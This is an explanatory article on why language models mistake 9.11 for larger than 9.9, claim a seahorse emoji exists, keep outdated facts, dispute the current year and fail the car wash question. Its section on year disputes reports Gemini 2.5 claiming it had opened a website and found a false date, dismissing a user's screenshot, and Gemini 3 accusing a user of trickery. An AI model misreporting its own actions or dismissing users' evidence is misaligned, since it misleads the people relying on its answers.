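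If tokenisation causes the error, models with one token per digit should avoid it, because they never receive "11" as a unit. Sandoval reports an error rate of 20 to 25 per cent for Mistral-7B, a model of this kind, against 95 to 100 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures would support the tokenisation account, but they can't be right as described, because Sandoval says that each model ran ten times, and ten runs can't produce a rate of 25 or 95 per cent.

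*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) provides better evidence. Levy and Geva compared Mistral-7B with Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. They trained probes, simple formulas for recovering a fact from a network's internal activity. Probes for the separate digits recovered every digit of a number in 91 per cent of cases for Llama and 92 per cent for Mistral, while probes for the number's overall value succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. So Llama receives "375" as one token but still represents the 3, the 7 and the 5.

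Llama's mistakes are consistent with it representing numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva asked it to compare whole numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6 per cent of the time when the units differed, 3 per cent when the tens differed and 8 per cent when the hundreds differed. A system that compared overall sizes should make the fewest mistakes in the hundreds. Levy and Geva also altered the model's internal representation of a single digit, for example to try to turn 375 into 325. The model then produced the exact number intended 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and came close in about half of cases. An earlier method that targeted the value as a whole produced the intended number less than 1 per cent of the time. The digits therefore have some influence on the answer, though the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

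If the same is true of decimals, which Levy and Geva did not test, the network can still distinguish the two digits in the token "11". It may have more trouble working out what they stand for. In the whole number 11 the first 1 means ten, but after a decimal point it means one tenth. A network that reads the digits after the point as a whole number would still put 11 above 9, however the software had split them. Tokenisation may make this mistake more likely, and the context may determine whether the model makes it.

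Sixth Tone found that ChatGPT did better comparing 13.80 with 13.11 than 13.8 with 13.11. With the extra zero, both numbers have two digits after the decimal point, so comparing those digits as whole numbers, 80 and 11, gives the right answer. The zero also makes 13.80 look less like a verse or version number. The improvement would be expected under either explanation, so it doesn't show which is correct.

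### What a network holds and what it answers

A model that gives the wrong answer may still have the right one in its network. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested this with numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The researchers gave models one worked example and then asked which of two numbers was larger. Separately, they trained a probe on 8,000 pairs to read the answer from the network's activity at the end of the question, and tested it on 1,600 new pairs.

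| Model | Correct when asked | Correct according to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | not tested |

The other four small models showed the same pattern. They answered correctly 51 to 64 per cent of the time, while the probe found the right answer in their internal activity at least 93 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 has no probe result because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its internal activity.

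Part of this gap comes from how the models responded to the worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, apparently because the correct answer came second in the example. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 always named the first. These models were copying a pattern and hardly attempting the comparison. Both lost this habit when given five examples in which the position of the correct answer varied.

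The comparison also favours the probe, which had 8,000 solved pairs to learn from while the models saw only one. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the seven small models on the same pairs, their average score rose from 57 to 92 per cent. Rewarding them for a clearer internal representation as well raised it to 95 per cent. The extra gain suggests a link between what the network represents and what it answers, but the researchers acknowledge that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

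Yuchi and colleagues didn't test 9.9 against 9.11 directly, but they report that the models compared numbers in the same notation with 100 per cent accuracy. This seems to conflict with Transluce's figure of 55 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, but the test numbers probably explain the difference. Yuchi and colleagues generated random numbers with two to nine digits before any decimal point, so two of them would seldom have the same whole-number part, as 9.9 and 9.11 do.

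Their results do suggest why such close pairs are hard. Another set of probes could read the approximate size of each number, with a typical error of about 2 per cent for Mistral-7B on the artificial data. Comparing two of these estimates identified the larger number no better than chance when the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the numbers was below 0.2, and for 9.9 and 9.11 it is about 0.12. A rough estimate would probably not be enough for this pair, and the model would have to use the digits correctly.

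Models show a similar weakness when they compare measurements. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested models on comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m and found that they were less accurate when the two quantities were close. The difference between the printed numbers and the difference between the units predicted the models' choices better than the actual lengths did.

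### How newer models do

The leading chatbots now answer the original question correctly. Opper's *Which number is larger?* asked 50 models to choose between 9.11 and 9.9, and 41 of the 48 answers were 9.9. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all answered correctly. The seven wrong answers came mostly from old or small models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. One of the seven, GLM 4.7 Flash, correctly rewrote the numbers as 9.110 and 9.900, then said that both had a 1 in the tenths place.

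In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 also answered correctly. By then the question was famous, so models may have seen the answer in training. But they can't all have memorised every similar pair, and when Opper asked four recent models about 9.9 and 9.12, they were right again.

The error persisted longer when the comparison was part of another problem. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that GPT-5, in one mode of Microsoft's office software, solved 10.9 = x + 10.11 and got −0.21 instead of 0.79. Treating 10.11 as the larger number, borrowing 1 to subtract the tenths and forgetting to take that 1 from the whole number gives −0.21. Claude 3 Haiku made what looks like the same mistake in Opper's poll when it claimed that 9.11 is larger by 0.21. A user in the OpenAI forum thread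 *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* tried a similar equation, 5.9 = x + 5.11. The model was right about 45 per cent of the time with the text on one line, but only about 10 per cent with the same text on three lines. Nobody would read a number in an equation as a Bible verse, so ambiguity about what the numbers mean cannot be the whole explanation.

Ni also found that frontier models could handle decimals accurately only up to a certain length. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed accurate on much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3. Ni takes such differences as support for the tokenisation account, since each company splits numbers into tokens in its own way, but the models also differ in many other ways.

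Some models that had learned to treat 9.11 as a decimal then did so even when asked about version numbers. In July 2025 Zhu asked several models "which version is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11". Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained the answer with decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also treated the numbers as decimals. Training seems to have changed how these models read such numbers by default without teaching them to switch reliably when the question specifies another reading.

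By September 2026 the difficulty had moved to more complicated rules. *SemVerBench* (2026) asked six frontier models whether a software version met a given requirement, under the rules of three systems that programmers use to install software. The models handled the simple forms perfectly but made systematic mistakes with harder ones. Putting the relevant rule in the context helped, but giving the models a more structured way to reason did not.

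## "Is there a seahorse emoji?"

There is no seahorse emoji in the standard list for phones and computers, because the Unicode Consortium, which sets that list, has never approved one. In September 2025, people found that ChatGPT would say there was one, print a fish or a horse, correct itself and try again, sometimes dozens of times. Unlike "December" and "9.11", which can each mean several things, this question has only one meaning that an ordinary user could intend, so ambiguity hardly excuses the mistake.

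Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* traces the first known case to a post on X from 8 October 2024, which got eight likes in a year. Two posts on 6 September 2025, one on Reddit and one on X, made the question famous. Other chatbots failed too. In *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, Tangermann describes asking Claude Sonnet 4, which replied "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji!" and showed a unicorn. It then wrote "Wait, no – that's a unicorn", offered a wave and rejected that too. Finally, it said that it did not display emojis reliably, but that the standard set definitely had a seahorse.

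The same model could correct itself quickly in one run and not at all in another. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* asked six models the question ten times each in September 2025. In one run, the Chinese model Kimi K2 showed a unicorn, a horse and an octopus, then correctly concluded that no official seahorse emoji exists. In another, it showed the same horse more than a dozen times, rejected it almost every time, and still claimed that there was a seahorse emoji.

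### How "seahorse" turns into a horse

The best-known explanation comes from a 2025 blog post by Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher. Vogel asked models for a plain "yes or no", which separates the claim that the emoji exists from the attempt to print it. According to duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, GPT-5 and Claude were among the models that answered that the emoji exists. Vogel then looked at what happens inside a network when it tries to produce the emoji. Spicker (2026) goes through that analysis in *The Model Has No Seahorse*.

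At each position in a text, the network holds a long list of numbers, called a vector, which every layer adjusts in turn. After the last layer comes the output layer, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the network's vector by the stored one, number by number, and adds up the results to give the token a score. The software then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. (The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds between the two tokens.)

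These scores are also called logits, which is why Vogel's method is called the logit lens. It applies the output layer to the vector from an earlier layer, producing a list of the tokens that the network would favour if it had to answer at that point. mlx.void.app's *The logit lens* credits the idea to a 2020 LessWrong post by a blogger called nostalgebraist, and calls the readings crude. Training fits the middle layers to pass useful numbers to later layers, but does not ensure that the output layer can decode them.

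With this method, Vogel found that the late layers contain something like "seahorse" and "emoji" combined. The lens can't display a seahorse emoji either, because it displays only existing tokens, so Vogel had to infer the combination from tokens related to its parts. Like the probes used on number comparisons, the lens shows what a network represents but not whether the network uses that representation.

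Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's short account of the next step. To print an emoji, the network must build a vector similar to the one stored for that emoji. For a seahorse, it effectively adds the vectors for "seahorse" and "emoji", much as older language software could add and subtract word vectors to reach related words. No stored vector matches the sum exactly, so the output layer gives the highest score to the closest one.

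As a toy example, suppose vectors have only three numbers, which measure how strongly something relates to the sea, to horses and to emoji. (Real vectors have thousands, and few of them have such a clear meaning.) The network has built the vector (1, 1, 2), with extra weight on "emoji" because an emoji should come next in the sentence. The fish emoji, whose vector is (1, 0, 1), scores 1×1 + 1×0 + 2×1 = 3.

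| Token | Stored vector | Score | Probability | Probability if a seahorse emoji existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 42% | 20% |
| horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 42% | 20% |
| the word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 16% | 7% |
| seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | – | 53% |

The probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so the missing emoji's share goes to the others. If someone asks for a fish emoji, the network goes through the same steps, but a stored vector matches what it has built, so it prints a fish. Before the output layer, there may be no sign of which request will fail.

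Spicker's claim that the network produces the substitute with the same confidence as an exact match is probably too strong. In the toy example the probability is split between two substitutes, and real models also switch between horses, unicorns and fish from one run to the next, which suggests that several candidates have similar probabilities. A wide spread might serve as a warning that nothing fits well, but ordinary text generation just picks one token and continues.

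The table also treats each emoji as one token, which is often wrong. Computers store most emoji as four bytes, and many models can write an emoji in pieces, down to one token per byte. The fish and horse emoji differ only in their last byte, and nearly all emoji share the first two. A model that writes in such pieces therefore starts an emoji before it has to choose the animal.

### Why the model corrects itself and fails again

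The network can recognise a horse emoji in the context, so after "the seahorse emoji is" and a horse, a likely continuation is a correction. But the context still contains "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji", and the likely continuation of a failed attempt is another attempt. The network builds much the same vector as before. The output layer may produce a different substitute, because the context now includes the correction, or it may produce the horse again, as Kimi K2's did.

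Reasoning does not always prevent this. In one run of SeahorseBench, OpenAI's small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b looped before it began its answer, repeatedly proposing the dolphin emoji and then rejecting it because a dolphin is not a seahorse.

Know Your Meme reports a rival explanation by Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen, who suggests that the software splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", and that "sea" leads the model to a tropical fish. On this account, the model then corrects itself because corrections such as "actually" are common in training text, and it gets stuck. This explains the corrections much as Vogel's account does. The split might also help explain why horses and unicorns turn up so often, even though a seahorse is a fish. However, a seahorse's head looks like a horse's, so a network could arrive at a horse without splitting the word.

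Tangermann attributes the failure to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to put pleasing the user ahead of telling the truth. That might explain why a model keeps trying when a user asks it to show the emoji, but it doesn't explain much when the user only asks whether the emoji exists, because "no" would be just as helpful an answer.

### Many people remember the emoji too

One likely reason the models say yes in the first place is that many people remember a seahorse emoji. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) calls this a classic case of the Mandela effect, a shared false memory named after the mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela had died in prison in the 1980s. People who remember the seahorse often describe it in detail, as small, with a curled tail and usually facing left. The petition *Reinstate the Seahorse Emoji to Our Keyboards* asks Unicode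 to bring back an emoji that was never on the keyboard. The petitioner had noticed that the keyboard has no seahorse and concluded that someone must have removed it.

The memory of a seahorse emoji is understandable, because one came close to being added to Unicode. Someone proposed it to the Unicode Consortium, which declined it in 2018. An earlier one did exist, in 1988. In *Long time no sea* (2026), the emoji researcher Matt Sephton describes finding it among the built-in pictures of a Japanese word processor, the Toshiba Rupo JW 95F. It took the dragon's place in the zodiac, since the Japanese word for seahorse means "the dragon's lost child". Emojipedia doubts that the memory comes from this obscure machine, probably rightly.

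Vogel offers two explanations for why models say there is a seahorse emoji. They may have learned it from people who misremember, or they may have inferred it independently, since Unicode has so many other sea creatures that a seahorse seems likely. If the first explanation is right, models should make this mistake mainly with emoji that people falsely remember, whereas if the second is right, they should make it with any popular animal that has no emoji.

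There is a little evidence that the models are guessing. Know Your Meme mentions a single screenshot from a ChatGPT user who got a similar breakdown by asking for a dragonfly emoji, which did not exist either and has no comparable following of people who remember it. According to the site, talk of the seahorse as a new Mandela effect surfaced in October 2024, the same month that ChatGPT first visibly failed. That model must have finished most of its training before then, so it can hardly have learned the claim from that discussion. It could still have learned it from older posts, and both explanations may be partly right.

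### Which mistake is about the world?

Spicker argues that the models' knowledge of the world, including what seahorses and emoji are, is correct here, and that their only error is about their own vocabulary, which has no token for a seahorse emoji. On this view, more factual training would not help.

This account explains well why a horse appears, but not why the model answers yes. Whether Unicode contains a seahorse is a minor fact about the world, and a model can get it wrong without printing any emoji. In a poll by the AI company Opper, GPT-5 answered yes and added that the seahorse has the code U+1F99F and arrived in 2018. The code is written in ordinary characters, so a missing emoji token can't explain the mistake. That code belongs to the mosquito, which was added in 2018. In Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse*, a page of eight models' replies to "Show me a seahorse emoji", three models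 gave the seahorse codes that belong to the deer, the dodo and the beaver.

A model with a token for every byte can write any character, even if it has no single token for that character or Unicode added it after the model's training. It can't write a seahorse emoji because Unicode doesn't have one, so no sequence of bytes represents it. A model that knew this could answer the question without knowing anything about its own tokens.

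When a model knows that Unicode has no seahorse emoji, the lack of one causes little trouble. In Artificial Analysis' *I want you to give me the sea horse emoji*, one model offered a carousel horse and explained that it was a stand-in because Unicode has no seahorse. Offering a horse is therefore not in itself evidence that a model is confused about the world. Wrongly saying that the emoji exists is evidence of confusion, but about the contents of a technical standard, and many people who know perfectly well what a seahorse is make the same mistake.

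### How later models answer

Some systems answered correctly at the height of the craze. Tangermann found that Google Search's AI Mode answered no and mentioned the Mandela effect. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI also answered correctly and had information about Vogel's blog post. By the time of Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, five newer models all answered no.

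| Model | Is there a seahorse emoji? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes, with the mosquito's code | Opper |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes, then a unicorn and a wave | Tangermann |
| Kimi K2 | Yes at first, later no in one of two published runs | SeahorseBench |
| o3 | No | Opper |
| Google's AI Mode | No | Tangermann |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Sonar Pro | No | Opper |

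As with 9.11, the newer models may have learned the answer to a famous question. Sonar Pro's reply cites Emojipedia and discussions of the seahorse on Hacker News, so it evidently had the answer in its context. That can't explain the answer from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released before the question became famous. A fairer test of the newer models would use missing emoji that nobody has written about.

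The form of the request also matters. "Show me the seahorse emoji" implies that there is one, while "Is there a seahorse emoji?" leaves it open. *PhantomBench* (2026) compared these two kinds of question using made-up concepts. The six main models it tested invented a meaning 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what a concept meant, but wrongly said yes only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed.

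Opper got a similar result when it asked six newer models to choose how to respond to a request for a message containing a seahorse emoji. All six chose to "present the seahorse emoji", although Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonar Pro pointed out that Unicode has none. Kimi K2.5, a successor to the model that had repeatedly shown the same horse, explained its choice and used a squid emoji in place of a seahorse.

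## Facts that change: old and new answers held at once

Unicode has never included a seahorse, so the right answer to that question has always been no. The accepted answers to many other questions have changed during the years a model's training text covers. A minor example is the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. A 2016 GPS survey put it at 1,611 metres, but some websites still give the old figure of 1,622.

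The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* reports how several models continue the words "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". GPT-2, a very early OpenAI model, wrote "about 1,000 metres". Later models had learned both published heights, 1,611 and 1,622 metres. They write "1" and a comma first, so the next token, "611" or "622", determines which height they give.

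| Model and context | 1,611 | 1,622 | Log-odds of 1,611 against 1,622 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, sentence alone | 75.3% | 23.7% | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o, sentence alone | 99.3% | 0.7% | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o, after "There is $1,622 in my bank account." | 32.1% | 67.9% | −0.7 |

This case resembles the invented example of the lighthouse at Carrow Head, but its numbers are real. When the author ran the plain sentence through GPT-4o 500 times at a temperature of 1, the model gave the new height 494 times and the old height six times.

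The remark about the bank account multiplied the odds in favour of the old height, 1,622, by about 300, making it more likely than the new one. ChatGPT added that the balance and the mountain's height "match perfectly". The remark is a stronger intervention than an ordinary rewording because it contains the wrong answer, and models often repeat numbers from their context.

Even so, multiplying a token's probability by 300 could not have made GPT-4o give just any height. All the other tokens together had a probability of about 0.001 per cent, so the same increase would bring them to only 0.3 per cent. GPT-4o could give the old figure because it already assigned that figure some probability. A balance of $1,634 would be a useful test, because it is a plausible height that no source gives for this mountain.

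Other models made different mistakes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ignored the bank balance and explained that a newer survey had replaced the old figure. But when the author asked it for a table of Australian states with their areas and highest elevations, it gave the old figure, 1,622, for Queensland. The author suspects that the model had learned this number as a fact about Queensland, separately from its facts about the mountain. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 mentioned both heights but called 1,622 the officially recognised height. All these models are now old, and the post tests only one mountain.

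### Why both figures survive

Pretraining rewards a network for predicting a page from 2010 just as much as a page from 2020. Whoever wrote the older page had good reason to write 1,622, and a network that gave this number no probability would predict the page badly. Nothing in the training process marks the later page as a correction of the earlier one, and the text often carries no date, a central point in the missing-date hypothesis about the mammoth question. Training therefore rewards the network for learning both figures.

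Older figures have also had longer to spread. People copy them into lists, school materials and other websites, and few of these copies change when a new measurement appears. A model may therefore give an outdated figure even if the newer one was published before its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both preferred the newer height. OpenAI doesn't say what is in its training text, so outsiders can't check which figure was more common there.

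Mount Bartle Frere did not shrink in 2016, so 1,611 metres is the better answer for any year. But "Barack Obama is the president" was true in 2011 and false in 1998, so a model needs to keep both the old and the new answer to a question about presidents and use the date to choose between them.

GPT-2's answer of 1,000 metres is a different kind of mistake from GPT-4o's 1,622. GPT-2 seems never to have learned the height, so rewording the question would not have helped. GPT-4o had learned it and needed only a less misleading context. Repeated sampling can help tell the two cases apart, just as a chatbot's three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai suggested that it didn't know the date. To answer a question about an event that happened after its training ended, a model needs new text in its context.

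### How firmly models attach facts to years

Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested whether models associate facts with the right periods in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They took 2,003 facts that were true for a known length of time, turned each into a question with its answer, and put various years, months and exact dates in front, making about 260 statements per fact. One statement is "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama", and another is the same but begins "In 1998". A model passes this comparison if it assigns the words "Barack Obama" a higher probability after the 2011 question than after the 1998 one.

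The researchers tested 18 open models from 2024, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The five most reliable won between 78 and 87 per cent of their comparisons. Averaged across all 18, the probability of the answer was highest for years when the fact was true, and fell gradually for years further from that period. The models had evidently learned roughly when these facts held.

The researchers then applied a much stricter standard, under which a model is reliable on a fact only if every correct date scores higher than every incorrect one. Gemma-2-27b-it, the best model by this standard, was reliable on about 17 per cent of the facts when the questions gave only a year, and on 11 per cent when questions with months and exact dates were included. Most of the other models were reliable on no more than 3 per cent.

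The figure of 11 per cent sounds worse than it is, because each fact involves hundreds of comparisons. If a model got each comparison right 99 per cent of the time, and the comparisons were independent, it would get 200 of them all right only about 13 per cent of the time. Many of the mistakes also involved dates near the start or end of a period, which a person might get wrong too.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts for which a model preferred a correct date to a wrong one in at least 95 per cent of comparisons, and measured how far off the wrong dates were in the remaining cases. Six per cent of those dates were at least three times the length of the correct period away from its midpoint. For Obama's eight years in office, that would mean 1988 or earlier. These mistakes are harder to excuse, because nobody who knows when Obama was president would find 1988 a better fit than 2011.

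Models also answered inconsistently when the precision of a date changed. If a fact is false throughout 1998, it is false on every day of 1998. Yet when the five best models were perfect on a fact at one level of precision, such as the year, they failed at another in 28 per cent of cases. Explaining the relation between years, months and days in the prompt raised the success rate only from 73 to 76 per cent, and putting the questions in chat format made no substantial difference.

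The study found that models were better at dating facts when the question had had more answers over time. If old and new answers simply interfered with each other, those facts should have been the hardest to place in time. One possible reason for the result, which the researchers did not test, is that people writing about an office with many holders usually say when each one served.

The test also differs from ordinary use, because it compares one answer across two years, whereas a chatbot has to choose between several answers for a single year. A model could give "Barack Obama" a higher probability for the 1998 question than for the 2011 one and still answer "Bill Clinton" for 1998, if Clinton's name were more likely still. The 11 per cent therefore measures how cleanly the model separates periods, not the share of dated questions it would answer correctly.

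In an earlier experiment, reported in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Bartek and Mikolov (2024) tested whether models could identify the month of an event. They collected 1,150 events from 2022 and 2023, such as Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google in May 2023, put each of the 24 months in front of each event, and checked which version a model assigned the highest probability. The largest model, Llama-3.1 70B, chose the right month 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing. The right month was among its first three choices 66.5 per cent of the time. When it dated the original sentence correctly, it also dated about two thirds of the paraphrases correctly.

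The two studies reached conflicting results on post-training. In the tests by Herel and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B's score fell from 31 to 17.6 per cent after its developers trained it to follow instructions. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found that such training mostly helped, and made Llama-3.1 70B 3.6 times as likely to be reliable on a fact. The tasks differ enough that both results could be right. Neither study covers the leading chatbots of 2026, whose providers rarely reveal the probabilities needed for these tests.

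### Chatbots that dispute the year

Users seldom mention the year when they ask who holds an office or how much a benefit pays, so the chatbot has to get the year from somewhere else. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, chatbots failed to do this.

In March 2025, a user on Google's developer forum described a conversation in which Gemini 2.5 insisted that it was May 2024 (*Time craziness from the past*, 2025). When the user sent a link to a website showing the time, Gemini replied that it had opened the site and found the same wrong date. It called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". Another forum member explained that language models have no internal clock and must be given the date.

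Google's own search engine made the mistake two months later. Android Authority (2025) reported on 28 May that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, answered "Is it 2025?" by saying that it was 2024. Search Engine Land (2025) collected several versions, including one that said it both was and wasn't 2025 and another that gave the date as 28 May 2024. The summaries correctly said that it wasn't 2021, but this is weak evidence of knowing the year, since a system that gave the year as 2024 would say the same.

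Google announced a correction within days. A reporter then tried the question again for TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) and usually, but not always, got the correct answer. The correct answer began "Yes, according to the provided information", which made the reporter suspect a manual fix. If so, Google may have put the year into the model's context.

BGR's opinion column *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* (2025) describes a summary that wrongly gave the year as 2024 and cited a Wikipedia article whose first sentence says that 2025 is the current year. The system had apparently found the right information and still produced the old answer.

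The best-known case followed in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and it initially had no internet connection. It rejected the year Karpathy gave and accused him of trickery, but once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users recalled similar arguments with language models about who the political leaders were.

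A model may also accept a date without treating it as real. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer who used Gemini 3 to edit an article about recent events quotes its summarised reasoning, which treated the article as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". This is plausibly because training text about years after the data ends is largely forecasts, fiction and made-up examples, so the model has learned to continue such text as hypothetical or fictional. That would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that models can correctly state the year in their system prompt while using verb tenses that fit a different year.

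The same model can behave differently in different products. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a user describes using Gemini as a coding agent to convert a website to another format. The agent offered to add links supporting some statements about a war. The links did not work, and the agent explained that it had treated 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several good, current links. The user suspected differences in training, but the app's access to the date and to web search would explain the result just as well.

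Errors about office-holders can arise in the same way. The US government launched a chatbot on its website America.gov on 29 September 2026, and within hours users found it calling the sitting president "former President Donald J. Trump", according to Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026). That phrase was correct from January 2021 to January 2025, and news reports used it throughout those four years. The chatbot may have repeated it for that reason, though one reply isn't enough to establish the cause. Some of the chatbot's other embarrassing answers were accurate. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that it contradicted Trump by correctly saying that Biden won the 2020 election.

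### What the date and a web search add

In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six commercial chatbots under much better conditions. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), they gave the chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news over 14 days. The questions came from six regional BBC services and were about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Each question stated the current date and had five possible answers, and the chatbots could search the web. All six models have since had successors.

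| Chatbot | Ordinary questions right | False premises noticed | False-premise questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Four of the six chatbots scored above 90 per cent on events that the BBC had usually reported within the previous day. Having answers to choose from helped them considerably. On a separate day in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent with multiple choice to about 71 per cent when the chatbots had to answer the same questions in their own words.

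Most of these questions were about facts the models could not have learned in training. When the researchers switched off web search for the questions on the United States and Canada, accuracy dropped from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent. That is still well above the 20 per cent expected by chance, since a model that knows the background to a story can often guess which option is plausible. Some of the correct answers without search were probably such guesses, so the models lacked even more of the facts than the drop suggests.

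Confusion about time seemed rare when the question included the date and search was switched on. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, and attributed only 27 to outdated information or a confused timeframe. The true number is probably higher, because they also found mixed-up dates among errors in other categories. A detail first reported that morning rarely has an older version that the model could give instead, so the audit is better evidence about missing facts than about superseded ones.

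Over 70 per cent of the errors came from the search stage. In 38.8 per cent of errors the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7 per cent it found a source on the same topic with different details. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore find conflicting versions of a fact there instead of in its training text. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language website that put the share at 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10.

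Such substitutions were especially common in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3 per cent, compared with 88.9 to 91.3 per cent for the other five services. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, notes that all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English sources. BBC Hindi also carried more local news, which was harder for the chatbots in every language, but this explains only part of the gap.

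The last two columns of the table come from a smaller test in English, in which each model answered 100 questions that each contained a false claim. One question attributed another organisation's figure to the Heritage Foundation. The four chatbots scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions from the same service, but between 19 and 70 per cent on the questions with false claims. GPT-5 accepted the false claim 64 per cent of the time.

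The scoring may exaggerate this collapse. The questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and the researchers describe the correct response as choosing not to answer. A chatbot that noticed the wrong organisation but still selected the genuine figure would have lost the point. This may partly explain why Claude noticed 78 per cent of the false premises but got only 46 per cent of the questions right. It is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's low score, since GPT-5 noticed only 36 per cent of the false premises. An outdated assumption in a question, such as the name of a minister who has resigned, is also a false premise, but the study does not report results for these separately.

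Facts that people rely on for years before they change need a different kind of test. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Searching the web doesn't always prevent this, because old answers stay online too. In the post about Mount Bartle Frere, a Google search for the mountain's height still showed the old figure of 1,622 metres at the top of the page.

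## "The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?"

Most of the errors in the previous section involved facts that had changed or that a model could not yet have learned. The car wash question depends on a fact that never changes and that every chatbot has presumably learned: a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. The user is asking for advice, but this fact determines the right answer, which is to drive.

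Li and colleagues trace the question to a post on the social network Mastodon from 15 February 2026. Its author told four chatbots "I want to wash my car", said the car wash was 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking.

### How models and people answered

Four days later Opper, which sells access to many companies' models, published a larger test. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that 42 of the 53 models said "walk". The models had no system prompt and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Opper then asked each model the same question ten more times.

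| "Drive" in ten reruns | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 3, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Most of the models' "walk" answers cited the short distance and the fuel saved by walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer came close to being right. It mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

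A right answer did not always come from recognising that the car has to be at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" the first time on the grounds that growing the food to replace a walker's calories pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten reruns, it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

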